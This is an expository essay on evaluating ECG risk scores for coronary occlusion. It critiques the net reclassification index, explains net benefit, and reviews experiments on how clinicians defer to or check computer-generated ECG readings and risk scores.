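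The OMI score's AUC of 0.87 in a new region is good evidence that the score is informative, and a rough calibration check is also reassuring. In the reconstructed counts, occlusions make up 1.2% of the low class (scores below 5), about 11% of the intermediate class (5 to 20) and 50% to 54% of the high class (above 20), so each rate falls within the range of its class. But the 41% isn't a reliable guide to how much better the new score is, and its confidence interval doesn't help because it covers only chance variation.

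### The defence

Pencina and colleagues proposed the index for use in addition to the AUC, so some of the criticism applies only to reporting it alone. A better defence is that its two components are informative when reported separately. In the worked example, a cardiologist learns much more from "a net 20% of occlusions moved up and a net 25% of other patients moved down" than from the combined 45%. Neither component depends on how common occlusions are. With two classes, they are the changes in sensitivity and specificity, which clinicians already know how to read. Reporting them separately would also have exposed the model with the overstated risks, because readers would have seen a gain of 17% next to a loss of 10%.

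This seems right, but with three classes each component still mixes large and small moves. The three extra low-risk occlusions in the worked example show up only in the full table, not in the 20%. Even sensitivity and specificity are only descriptive. Van Calster and colleagues warn that at most clinically relevant cutoffs, an incorrect model can beat the correct one on any such classification measure, so they would report these figures only to supplement better ones.

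They also call the NRI invalid, despite its wide use. The journal version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), reviews 32 measures and recommends that every report include the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the condition. *New 10-Year Atherosclerosis Cardiovascular Disease Risk Score*, a study of women in the US military, still treats any positive NRI as an improvement in prediction.

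### Net benefit and the 57-to-1 trade

Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin proposed for prediction models in 2006, forces the user to state how bad each kind of error is. It applies to one decision at a time:

Net benefit = (true positives ÷ all patients) − (false positives ÷ all patients) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here t is the decision threshold, the level of risk at which acting and not acting seem equally good. A clinician with a threshold of 10% would accept up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, so each false positive counts for one ninth of a true positive. People disagree about thresholds, so researchers usually draw a decision curve, which shows net benefit across all reasonable thresholds. For ovarian tumour surgery, Van Calster and colleagues use a range of 5% to 40%, based on conversations with clinicians in several countries.

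Net benefit is lower for the model that overstated the risk of 100 patients. At a threshold of 20%, each false positive offsets a quarter of a true positive. The model gains 10 true positives but adds 90 false positives, which offset 90 ÷ 4 = 22.5 true positives. The net loss is equivalent to 12.5 true positives per 1,000 patients.

For the OMI score, the first decision to consider is whether to keep a patient under observation. If clinicians observed everyone in the intermediate or high class, using HEAR they would observe 193 of the 209 patients with an occlusion and 1,516 patients without one. Using the new score, they would observe 181 and 838. Switching from HEAR to the new score would miss about 12 more occlusions and spare about 678 other patients from observation, or one extra miss for every 57 patients spared.

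So the new score is better than HEAR only if a missed occlusion is less bad than about 57 needless observations, which corresponds to a threshold of 1.7% or higher. A hospital could also observe everyone. The next table shows the net benefit per 1,000 patients of all three policies, under three views of how bad a miss is. The highest number in each row marks the best policy.

| One miss is as bad as | Threshold | Observe everyone | HEAR | New score |
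|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 150 needless observations | 0.7% | 57.3 | 55.6 | 53.4 |
| 75 needless observations | 1.3% | 51.1 | 52.6 | 51.7 |
| 30 needless observations | 3.2% | 32.4 | 43.3 | 46.6 |

HEAR is the best of the three only when a miss is as bad as roughly 57 to 98 needless observations. Observing everyone is better above that range, and the new score is better below it.

If a score of 5 on the new scale means a 5% risk, a clinician who stops observing patients below that cutoff is treating a missed occlusion as no worse than 19 needless observations. The researchers don't defend that weighting. Their target is for more than 99% of low-risk patients to have no occlusion, but that limits only the group's average risk, and a patient with a score of 4.9 would be well above the average.

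The figure of 57 is uncertain. Rounding in the published percentages could put it anywhere from about 50 to 63. Chance probably matters more, because the comparison depends on 28 misses against about 16, and a few patients either way would change the ratio a lot. This is true even though the study's 209 occlusions meet an early rule of thumb, cited by Van Calster and colleagues, that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the condition.

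The figure of 678 may also overstate the benefit. Patients with another kind of heart attack still need observation, and the score spares little observation for low-risk patients who stay for repeat tests anyway.

The new score does much better when the decision is whether to call the catheterisation team. Its high class contains 31 to 37 more occlusions and 32 to 38 more false alarms than HEAR's high class. That is about one extra false alarm for each extra occlusion, which most cardiologists would probably accept.

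HEAR is a weak comparator, however, because physicians also read the ECG. The physician reviewers found about 30 more occlusions than the new score's high-risk class but raised about 140 more false alarms, so their readings have the higher net benefit if finding an occlusion is worth more than about four false alarms. The NRI of 41% combines the decisions about observation and catheterisation into one number, although the new score could be worth using for one decision and not the other.

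All of these figures assume that clinicians act on the class every time, and testing that takes a different kind of study.

### What a reclassification report should contain

- The decision that follows from each risk class, with cutoffs that the researchers fixed in advance and can justify by the harms of each error.
- The source of the old classification, including whether treating clinicians assigned it or the researchers calculated it afterwards.
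- A full table of moves from old class to new class, in numbers of patients, with separate panels for patients with and without an occlusion.
- The number of occlusions in the low-risk class under each score, and the share of all occlusions that this represents.
- The two NRI components with their own denominators and confidence intervals, if the researchers use the index at all, and no P value for the sum.
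- The AUC of both scores on the same patients, a calibration plot for any score that gives a probability, and the spread of predicted risks in patients with and without an occlusion.
- Net benefit for each decision across a range of thresholds, compared with treating everyone, treating no one and what clinicians already do.
- The number of patients who moved down a class and had another serious diagnosis, such as a heart attack without an occlusion.

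## Designing a test that separates checking from deferring

To find out how clinicians use a risk score, an experiment has to distinguish those who check the ECG tracing from those who defer to the score, even when both groups give the same answer.

### Why agreement proves nothing

Suppose a physician reads 85% of ECGs correctly, a model reads 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 78% of ECGs even if the physician never sees the model's output. Agreement is higher when most patients have no occlusion. If each calls 5% of ECGs positive, they will agree on at least 90%, even if they never call the same one positive.

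Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from a model. Eleven saw the model's output from the start, and eight gave a first answer before seeing it. Their final answers matched the model's on 91% and 89% of findings, respectively. The gap was wider on the 11% of findings that the model had flagged, where the first group agreed with the flag 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

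Counting agreement with right and wrong advice separately is better, but making the same mistake as the model doesn't prove that a clinician deferred to it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about ten defined over-reliance as giving a final answer that matches wrong advice. That definition includes cases where the person had already given the same answer before seeing the advice.

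### Four designs and their costs

In the most direct design, the clinician reads the ECG unaided, records an answer, sees the score and then gives a final answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used this design. It captures every changed answer, but people may stick to an answer once they have recorded it, or read the ECG more carefully because they know they must commit to one. The eight radiologists in Fogliato's study changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and about 5% of those that had disagreed with the model.

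Recording an answer before seeing the model's output seems to have helped participants resist bad advice, but it also led them to reject some good advice. On the findings with the most reliable reference standard, their accuracy was 66% when the model was wrong, compared with 62% for the group that saw its output immediately. When the model was right, their accuracy was 94%, compared with 96%. These differences are small given that the groups had only eight and eleven people. An experiment of this kind will probably underestimate deference in an emergency department, where the machine's statement is already on the tracing when clinicians first read it.

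A second design randomly assigns clinicians or cases to receive advice or no advice. Clinicians don't have to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, so the task is closer to ordinary work. However, researchers can't see when an individual clinician changes their mind. They can measure only average effects, and they usually need more readings to detect them.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 medical students nine prescribing scenarios each: three without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with wrong ones. Each scenario contained one dangerous prescription. The students missed it in 49% of scenarios without alerts, 8% with correct alerts and 78% when the software flagged a safe drug instead. Many of the misses with wrong alerts would therefore have happened without any alert, and the wrong alerts added about 29 percentage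 points.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) had no condition without AI advice. Twenty radiology residents read 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI risk percentage that was either right or deliberately wrong. Their management decisions were correct in 84% of cases with right advice and 67% with wrong advice. The design can't show whether right advice improved their decisions, wrong advice worsened them, or both.

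In a crossover with a washout period, each clinician reads the same cases with and without advice, several weeks apart, so that they forget their first answers. This design needs fewer clinicians because each is compared with themselves. But people often give different answers to the same case on different days, and in a crossover this inconsistency can look like an effect of the advice.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British breast-screening readers assess 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with AI. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, the opposite of what deference would produce. Both changes would occur if the readers had become less willing to recall women in the second round. A comparison group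 that read the cases twice without AI would show how much of the change came from the AI.

The fourth design, planting wrong advice, can be added to any of the others. It is often necessary because a model that is right 95% of the time makes only two errors in 40 ECGs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists correct suggestions for the first ten mammograms, to make the system credible, and wrong ones for 12 of the next 40.

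Errors invented for a test may not resemble real ones. Dusunceli Atman's wrong percentages differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 points, a gap that an experienced reader may easily spot. A real error can be much less obvious, like the Swedish man's score of 0.49. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing ECGs that the real model got wrong.

For an ECG score, a good compromise would be to randomise clinicians to see no score, a score from the start, or a score only after recording their own first reading. Comparing the last two groups would show how much recording a first reading changes behaviour. Having clinicians read a few ECGs twice without a score would measure their ordinary inconsistency.

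### Switches and appropriate reliance

When a clinician and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so there are four possible outcomes.

| First reading | Advice | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician keeps the first reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switch from wrong to right | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switch from right to wrong | Correct self-reliance |

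Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turn these outcomes into two measures:

Relative AI reliance = switches from wrong to right ÷ readings that began wrong and received right advice

Relative self-reliance = right readings kept ÷ readings that began right and received wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a clinician who always told correct advice from incorrect advice would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the advice confirms the first answer, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment.

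Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the group that received advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Participants therefore abandoned 28.1% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, which means they followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice. Someone who gave way at random in three of every ten disagreements would get about the same results, so the 71.9% is doubtful evidence for the researchers' view that participants could recognise wrong advice.

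For a second group, the software highlighted the words that had influenced its advice. Those participants followed correct advice 38.9% of the time and wrong advice 30.6%, which suggests some ability to tell them apart. This gap in switch rates is the most useful result for detecting deference. A clinician who checks the tracing effectively should switch to the model's answer more often when the model is right, while one who defers will switch about equally often whether it is right or wrong. Equal rates alone don't establish deference, because a clinician who checks carefully but can't tell who is right can also produce them, so the process evidence below is needed as well.

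*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the "switch fraction" as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. This rate pools right and wrong advice, so it hides the difference between how often people switch to each.

### Weight of advice

If clinicians estimate a probability instead of answering yes or no, researchers can measure how far they move towards the model:

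Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a physician moves from a first estimate toward the model's. A physician who first puts the chance of an occlusion at 20%, sees a model estimate of 80% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it in full. The measure is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. Both numbers must also be on the same scale, so a physician's percentage can't be compared with a score such as 0.93 that isn't a calibrated probability.

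Physicians should give a lot of weight to advice from a model that is much more accurate than they are, so a high weight isn't necessarily a fault. Researchers should therefore report the weight separately for right and wrong advice.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, use a variant of the standard formula that divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice. The two formulas give the same result when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. But the variant ignores direction, so a physician who starts at 20%, sees advice of 60% and drops to 10% gets a weight of 0.17 for moving away from the advice, whereas the standard formula gives −0.25.

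In a crossover, ordinary inconsistency can look like reliance on the model. If a pathologist estimates 30% one day and 36% two weeks later without looking at the model's 40%, the variant still gives a weight of 0.6. Rosbach and colleagues found an average weight of 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with a ten-second countdown, and part of both figures may be ordinary inconsistency.

### The denominator

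Suppose clinicians make 240 readings in an experiment and receive wrong advice on 40 of them. In 28 of those 40, the clinician's first answer is right, but in 7 of the 28 the clinician switches to the wrong answer. These seven errors can be reported in at least three ways.

| Calculation | Rate | Meaning |
|---|---:|---|
| 7 ÷ 28 | 25% | How often wrong advice overturned a right answer |
| 7 ÷ 40 | 17.5% | How often wrong advice caused a new error |
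| 7 ÷ 240 | 2.9% | Share of all readings that wrong advice spoiled |

The 25% is the best measure of the clinicians' behaviour, and equals 1 minus their relative self-reliance. The 2.9% depends heavily on how many errors the researchers planted. If they had planted 80 instead of 40, the same behaviour would have given 5.8%. If the other 12 readings with wrong advice were wrong before the advice and stayed wrong after it, a researcher who didn't record first answers would count 19 acceptances of wrong advice out of 40, or 47.5%.

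The 25% switch rate is also the easiest figure to apply to a hospital. If a model is wrong on 5% of ECGs and clinicians would have read 70% of those correctly on their own, a 25% switch rate means that the model turns about nine correct readings per 1,000 ECGs into wrong ones.

In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a model's estimate in view. An estimate was correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum for a type of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert who had been right alone followed the model to a wrong answer. Rosbach and colleagues report this as an automation bias rate of 7%.

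This error was possible only when the expert's first estimate was right and the model's advice was wrong, but those 560 estimates include all the other cases too. If 140 of them met both conditions, the rate in the first row of the table would be 27%. So we can't conclude from the 7% rate that experts resist wrong advice 93% of the time. Rosbach and colleagues compare it with rates of 6% to 11% in earlier research, but that comparison is meaningful only if the earlier studies used the same denominator.

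They also conclude that the experts were largely unwilling to follow advice that contradicted them, because the experts followed such advice in only 67 of the 560 estimates. The right denominator is the number of estimates in which the advice contradicted the expert, which must be smaller than 560.

Of those 67 changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 introduced one, a net loss of nine correct classifications. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the model's help. Without time pressure, for example, their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A model can improve the average estimate and still lead experts to place more patients on the wrong side of a treatment threshold, though a difference of nine could easily be due to chance.

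### Watching how clinicians read

Reading time is the easiest evidence of checking to collect. A physician who accepts a score after two seconds can't have studied the ECG's 12 leads. Software can record this time automatically, as the web platform in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) did for each case physicians reviewed.

Less extreme reading times are hard to interpret. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the mean reading time from 21 to 13 seconds, while sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28%. In Fogliato's experiment, the two groups took about the same time, although one group followed the model more than the other.

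Gommers, Verboom and colleagues used eye tracking in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* and found that 12 radiologists looked at less of the breast with AI support (9.5% of its area, against 11.1% without it) but longer at the suspicious region. Their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, so looking at less of an image can simply be efficient.

Looking at the right place doesn't prove that a clinician checked the advice. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an early study of radiologists searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of their errors, they never looked at the nodule. In another 25% they looked for less than 600 milliseconds, and in 45% they looked for longer and still judged it wrongly. In Taib's study, readers missed far more cancers when the AI had missed them, yet their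 fixation rate hardly changed, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Lyell and colleagues note that some people accept wrong advice after viewing all the information needed to refute it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

Gaze data are better evidence that someone did not check than that they did. Leads II, III and aVF show the lower wall of the heart, and a physician who accepts a warning of an occlusion there without looking at any of them has almost certainly deferred. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* (Amani-Beni, Darouei and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 studies of ECG reading, with 573 participants. Experts looked sooner at the critical leads, especially V1, V2 and II. But few of the studies reported calibration, lost data or how they drew the boundaries between leads, so it is hard to judge whether a reader skipped a lead.

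A digital viewer that logs which leads a clinician opens is cheaper than an eye tracker, but it changes the task because a standard ECG shows all 12 leads at once.

Researchers can also ask clinicians why they changed an answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some residents said the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. When their confidence changed but their answer didn't, trust was the main reason. Such answers are useful, although people don't always know why they changed their minds.

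### What can distort the result

Too many planted errors can teach readers to distrust the advice. Schemmer's participants received wrong advice half the time, although the model was 86% accurate, and Taib's readers received wrong advice on 28 of 60 cases. A clinician who notices so many errors will probably check the advice more than a clinician who uses a good model every day.

If the advice is wrong at a realistic rate of 5% and 70% of first readings are correct, researchers need 800 readings to obtain the 28 informative ones in the worked example. Including many patients with the disease may make readers more vigilant, so *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* treats its results as comparisons between conditions, not as rates to expect in practice.

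Written cases have no consequences for a patient, which could bias the result in either direction. Participants may take less care, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. They also lack information that could expose an error. According to *Investigating the effect of clinical history before electrocardiogram interpretation*, clinicians who review ECGs afterwards are more likely to accept a wrong computerised reading than those who read them first, perhaps because the reviewers have no access to the patient. Clinicians also seem to defer less when the stakes are higher. In Fogliato's experiment, seeing the model's flag from the start raised agreement with it from 65% to 76% for non-critical findings, but only from 65% to 67% for critical ones.

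A study with few readers gives fragile results, however many cases each one reads. If one clinician made all seven switches in the worked example, the 25% would describe that person, not clinicians in general. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* had three readers, while *First, do NOHARM* (2025) had 101 physicians, who answered six cases each. But large samples often consist of the wrong people. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay participants.

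Researchers who use angiography as the reference standard can also mark readers wrong for missing occlusions that the ECG didn't show. Angiography shows whether an artery was blocked, but most of the occlusions that the 2023 OMI score missed had no diagnostic changes on the ECG. A physician who accepts a low score for one of those patients may have checked the tracing carefully. Researchers can have experts read every ECG without seeing the score or the angiogram, then separately analyse the ECGs on which the experts could recognise the occlusion.

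### Recording decisions as well as readings

Changing the reading of an ECG doesn't always change the treatment. In *Interpretations of and management actions following electrocardiograms in symptomatic patients*, an expert panel reviewed 300 ECGs from general practice. The panel disagreed with the doctor's management in 35 cases, but also disagreed with the reading in only 15 of them. A wrong reading can also be harmless. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, physicians left the computer's wrong diagnosis uncorrected in 36 patients, 12 of whom received inappropriate anticoagulants.

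Advice can therefore affect decisions without affecting readings, as it did in an experiment with residents that the next section covers. Among the less experienced residents in Dusunceli Atman's study, wrong advice was also associated with a larger fall in correct management decisions (32 percentage points) than in correct readings (19 points).

Clinicians in an ECG experiment should state, both before and after they see the score, whether they would call the catheterisation team, repeat the ECG within minutes, wait for troponin or send the patient home. The intermediate options matter because a clinician who sees nothing convincing on the tracing may reasonably respond to a high score by repeating the ECG. If the form offers only "occlusion" and "no occlusion", that clinician will appear to have either ignored the score or deferred to it.

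## Experiments with computer-generated ECG readings

Most controlled experiments on computer advice about ECGs tested printed diagnostic statements rather than machine-learning risk scores. Some used statements from the ECG software of the time, which mostly followed hand-written rules, and others used statements that researchers wrote themselves. In both cases, clinicians saw a named diagnosis and could look for its signs on the tracing. They can't do that with a score of 0.93, so the results may not fully apply to risk scores.

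### Average gains from a printed reading

Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, gave 40 family physicians and general internists in Minnesota ten written cases, each with an ECG. A random half also received computer-generated reports. These physicians agreed with the patients' clinical diagnoses more often than those without reports, especially in two cases where the diagnosis was uncommon and the report mentioned it. They spent an average of about 45 seconds on each ECG, 15 seconds (25%) less than the other group. Because the two groups were different people, the gain in agreement can't come from seeing the same ECG twice.

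Computer readings also helped cardiologists. In *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making* (Brailer, Kroch and Pauly, 1997), 22 cardiologists each read 80 ECGs in 40 clinically matched pairs, with a computer reading for one ECG in each pair. With the computer reading, they took 28% less time and came closer to an expert benchmark, without more false positives. It helped most on ECGs with many unambiguous diagnoses, which are a poor match for OMI triage because the difficult tracings there are subtle.

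The largest experiment is also the hardest to interpret. In *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*, Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023) recruited 892 people, from medical students and nurses to cardiology fellows (doctors training as cardiologists). Participants read 30 ECGs, each with a short clinical statement, then read the same 30 in a new order with a computer report added. Accuracy rose by 15.1% and the time per ECG fell by 52 seconds.

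Participants always saw the report on their second reading of each ECG, so the comparison also includes any benefit of having seen the ECG before. The time saving is more than three times what Hillson and colleagues found. Familiarity probably explains part of that difference and may also explain some of the accuracy gain. With 892 participants, the confidence interval is narrow (14.3% to 16.0%), but a larger sample does not remove an order effect.

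### When the reading is wrong

Hillson and colleagues found that physicians who saw computer-generated reports were more likely to give a diagnosis consistent with the report, even when it was wrong. The comparison group read the same ECGs without reports, so physicians and software finding the same tracings difficult doesn't fully explain the result. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti reached a similar conclusion in *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (2003). Novotny, Bond and colleagues report in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) that 30 residents in the 2003 study read 23 ECGs with or without computer diagnoses, and that wrong advice significantly influenced them.

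Novotny and colleagues ran a larger experiment of their own at a hospital in Brno, Czech Republic. Fifteen cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties, such as oncology and gastroenterology, each read the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds. In one round they had no suggestions. In another, each ECG came with a single suggested diagnosis, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong for half of the ECGs. In the last round, each ECG came with four suggestions, one of which was right. The fellows had no patient information and no time limit.

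When shown a single suggestion, the fellows accepted it about 89% of the time if it was right and 37% of the time if it was wrong. They would have made some of the same mistakes without the suggestion. The researchers had every fellow's unaided reading of every ECG, so they could have counted how often a wrong suggestion replaced a right answer, but they report overall agreement and accuracy instead.

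They report the effects on accuracy as odds ratios. The regression has terms for every condition except a wrong suggestion, so each ratio is a comparison with a wrong suggestion. The largest, 10.87 for a right suggestion, can easily be misread as a comparison with no suggestion. The table below converts the ratios into approximate accuracies. It assumes that fellows given a right suggestion were correct as often as they accepted it, and it ignores the regression's adjustments for experience and confidence.

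| Suggestions with the ECG | Odds ratio for a correct reading | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| One, wrong | 1 (reference) | 42% |
| None | 1.40 | 50% |
| Four, one of them right | 4.43 | 76% |
| One, right | 10.87 | 89% |

A correct suggestion raised accuracy by roughly 39 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by roughly 8. A fellow who copied every suggestion would have scored 100% with correct suggestions and 0% with wrong ones. The fellows seem to have recognised many correct diagnoses once they saw them, although the deliberate errors may also have been easy to reject.

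When the computer's suggestion was wrong, the fellows rejected it about 63% of the time but were correct only about 42% of the time. On about a fifth of these ECGs, then, they rejected the computer's error but made a different one. This can't happen with a yes-or-no question, such as whether an artery is blocked, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one.

Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, analysed the same 9,000 readings and reported much larger harm, with accuracy dropping by 43.20% among the cardiology fellows and 58.95% among the others when the suggestion was wrong. These figures probably compare wrong suggestions with right ones. An odds ratio of 1.40 corresponds to a fall of at most about 8.4 percentage points, whatever the starting accuracy, whereas the table shows a 47-point gap between right and wrong suggestions. Quoting 43%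 or 59% as the harm from a wrong suggestion, compared with no suggestion, therefore probably overstates it several times over.

Cardiology fellows were also less confident in their correct readings when the computer's suggestion was wrong. On a scale of 1 to 10, their average confidence in these readings was 7.76 with a wrong suggestion and 8.40 with a right one. Confidence was a weak guide to accuracy in every condition, and Bond and colleagues found it even weaker when the suggestion was wrong. A senior doctor therefore can't rely on a junior colleague's confidence to identify errors caused by wrong suggestions.

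### A wrong reading that changed the treatment

Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, tested how a false computer reading of one ECG affected residents' decisions. At teaching conferences, 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine heard about a patient with chest pain and took a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts showed only the ECG, and others added the false reading. Little White Coats' *Article review* (2010), a physician's blog post about the study, reproduces it: the reading suggested an inferior infarct and then gave "ACUTE MI" in capitals between rows of asterisks. The patient had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, and her coronary arteries were normal.

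The false statement did not significantly change how residents classified the ECG. But 30% of those who saw the statement recommended urgent revascularisation (reopening the artery), compared with 10% of those who didn't. Among the 48 residents who read the ECG as showing ischaemia or infarction, the figures were 54% and 25%.

The result for the 48 residents is fragile. The percentages and the P value of 0.048 fit 15 of 28 residents against 5 of 20, and if one of those 15 had chosen differently, P would have been about 0.08. The difference among all 105 residents is less fragile (P = 0.01), but it is still based on a single tracing with an unusually emphatic label.

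The claim that the statement changed treatment without changing interpretation also depends on the answer form. Residents could call the ECG diagnostic of ischaemia or infarct, nondiagnostic, or normal. A resident who first suspected mild ischaemia and then became convinced of a heart attack after reading "ACUTE MI" would have ticked the same box. The statement may well have changed interpretations in ways the form didn't record.

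Advice seems to influence clinicians even when it agrees with what they already think. Nearly half of the residents misread the ECG as ischaemia or infarction, and the false statement made those residents more willing to act on their mistake. Schemmer and colleagues' proposed reliance measures would miss this effect because they count only cases where the advice contradicts the first answer.

### How much expertise matters

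In the Brno experiment, the cardiology fellows accepted 30.7% of wrong suggestions and the other fellows 42.3%. Bond and colleagues conclude that automation bias affects less expert physicians more. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The difference wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.13), and each group had only 15 people, however many ECGs they read. Both groups were also junior, averaging 36 and 28 months of experience, so the experiment can't show how consultants would behave.

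The 9,000 readings make some of the other results look more certain than they are. The regression gives an odds ratio of 0.74 for being a non-cardiology fellow, with a confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.82. An interval that narrow suggests the researchers treated the readings as independent, although each fellow contributed 300 of them. The ratio also measures overall accuracy, and lower accuracy doesn't show that a fellow followed the machine more.

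The cardiology fellows were more accurate than the other group without a suggestion, but the two groups did about equally well with a correct one. Kashou and colleagues found a similar pattern, with accuracy rising by 19.9% among medical students, 16.2% among nurses and 10.9% among cardiology fellows. However, people who start with more errors have more to correct, and novices may also gain more from seeing an ECG twice. These results show who benefits from a computer reading, but they are weaker evidence of who defers to it.

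A less expert reader who follows advice more often may also be making a sensible choice. If a nurse reads 60% of ECGs correctly and the software reads 85% correctly, following the software on most disagreements will produce better results than resisting it. It would be worrying if a novice followed right and wrong advice at the same rate. Neither group in Brno did that, but the non-cardiology fellows came closer. They accepted right suggestions 45 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 59 points for the cardiology fellows.

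Expertise didn't make the cardiology fellows well calibrated either. They were more confident than the others even when their readings were dangerously wrong. In routine care, more experienced physicians don't always disagree with the machine more often. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* reports that physicians with 16 to 23 years of experience changed more readings than those with over 36.

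### One suggestion or four

Across right and wrong suggestions combined, the fellows in Brno were more accurate with four suggestions than with one. Novotny and colleagues think the longer list protected them against anchoring, the tendency to favor the first answer a person sees, because readers have to compare several diagnoses with the tracing instead of simply accepting one. They suggest that ECG machines print several diagnoses, perhaps with a likelihood for each.

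Much of the gain could have come from the format. The fellows had to write their own diagnosis in the round without suggestions, but the last round was a multiple-choice test that always included the right answer. With four options, a fellow who knew half the answers and guessed at random on the rest would score 62.5%, which accounts for about half of the rise from 50% to 76%. Ruling out one or two implausible options before guessing would account for more.

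The order of the rounds is another problem. Half of the fellows started without suggestions and half with one, which balances practice effects between those two rounds. But everyone saw the four suggestions last, on ECGs they had already read twice. Novotny and colleagues accept that the fellows may have trained themselves, though they note that nobody received feedback and that the rounds were four weeks apart.

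The evidence that four suggestions made the fellows think harder is also weak. The researchers cite a closer link between confidence and accuracy in that round. But the correlation was only slightly higher with four suggestions than with none for the cardiology fellows (0.23 versus 0.21), and it was lower for the other fellows (0.18 versus 0.21).

Whether a list would help in practice depends on how accurate the software is. Based on the approximate accuracies above, a single suggestion would do as well as the list if it were right a little over 70% of the time, and better if it were right more often. In Brno it was right 50% of the time, which favoured the list. The comparison also overstates the list's benefit, because real software would sometimes leave out the right diagnosis.

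### Good advice that clinicians didn't use

In several experiments, clinicians gained less from a computer reading than they could have. In *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation* (1983), nine readers interpreted ECGs from 180 patients whose diagnoses had been established from evidence other than the ECG. The readers were right 54% of the time before they saw the computer report and 62% after, while the program alone was right 76% of the time. The program used statistical classification rather than the hand-written rules of most ECG software.

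In *Do computer generated ECG reports improve interpretation*, Goodacre, Webster and Morris (2001) studied ten junior doctors in emergency medicine. Each read 50 ECGs, half of them with a computer report. The doctors made major errors on 22.4% of ECGs without a report and 18.4% with one, a difference that chance could explain. The computer reports had major errors on two of the 50 ECGs (4%). Even the upper end of the confidence interval for the computer's error rate (13.5%) was below the doctors' error rate when they had its reports.

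Since 2024, researchers have also tested advice from machine-learning models. In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026), for example, six cardiologists read ECGs before and after seeing a model's score. But in *Tell Me or Show Me*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) returned to written diagnoses. They showed 23 physicians at a German university hospital nine ECGs: three alone, three with the relevant segments marked, and three with a full written diagnosis. The researchers prepared the markings and diagnoses themselves, but told the physicians that a very good, though imperfect, algorithm had produced them. The written diagnoses were always right, yet the physicians' accuracy with them was only 80%, compared with 66% with the markings and 56% with the ECG alone.

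The next table shows how much of the available improvement the clinicians achieved in each of the three experiments with printed readings. The last column is their actual gain divided by the gain they would have made by copying every report.

| Experiment | Measure | Unaided | With report | Report alone | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1983 program | Correct diagnoses | 54% | 62% | 76% | 36% |
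| Goodacre and colleagues | ECGs read without a major error | 77.6% | 81.6% | 96% | 22% |
| Grundgeiger and colleagues | Marks for correct diagnosis | 56% | 80% | 100% | 55% |

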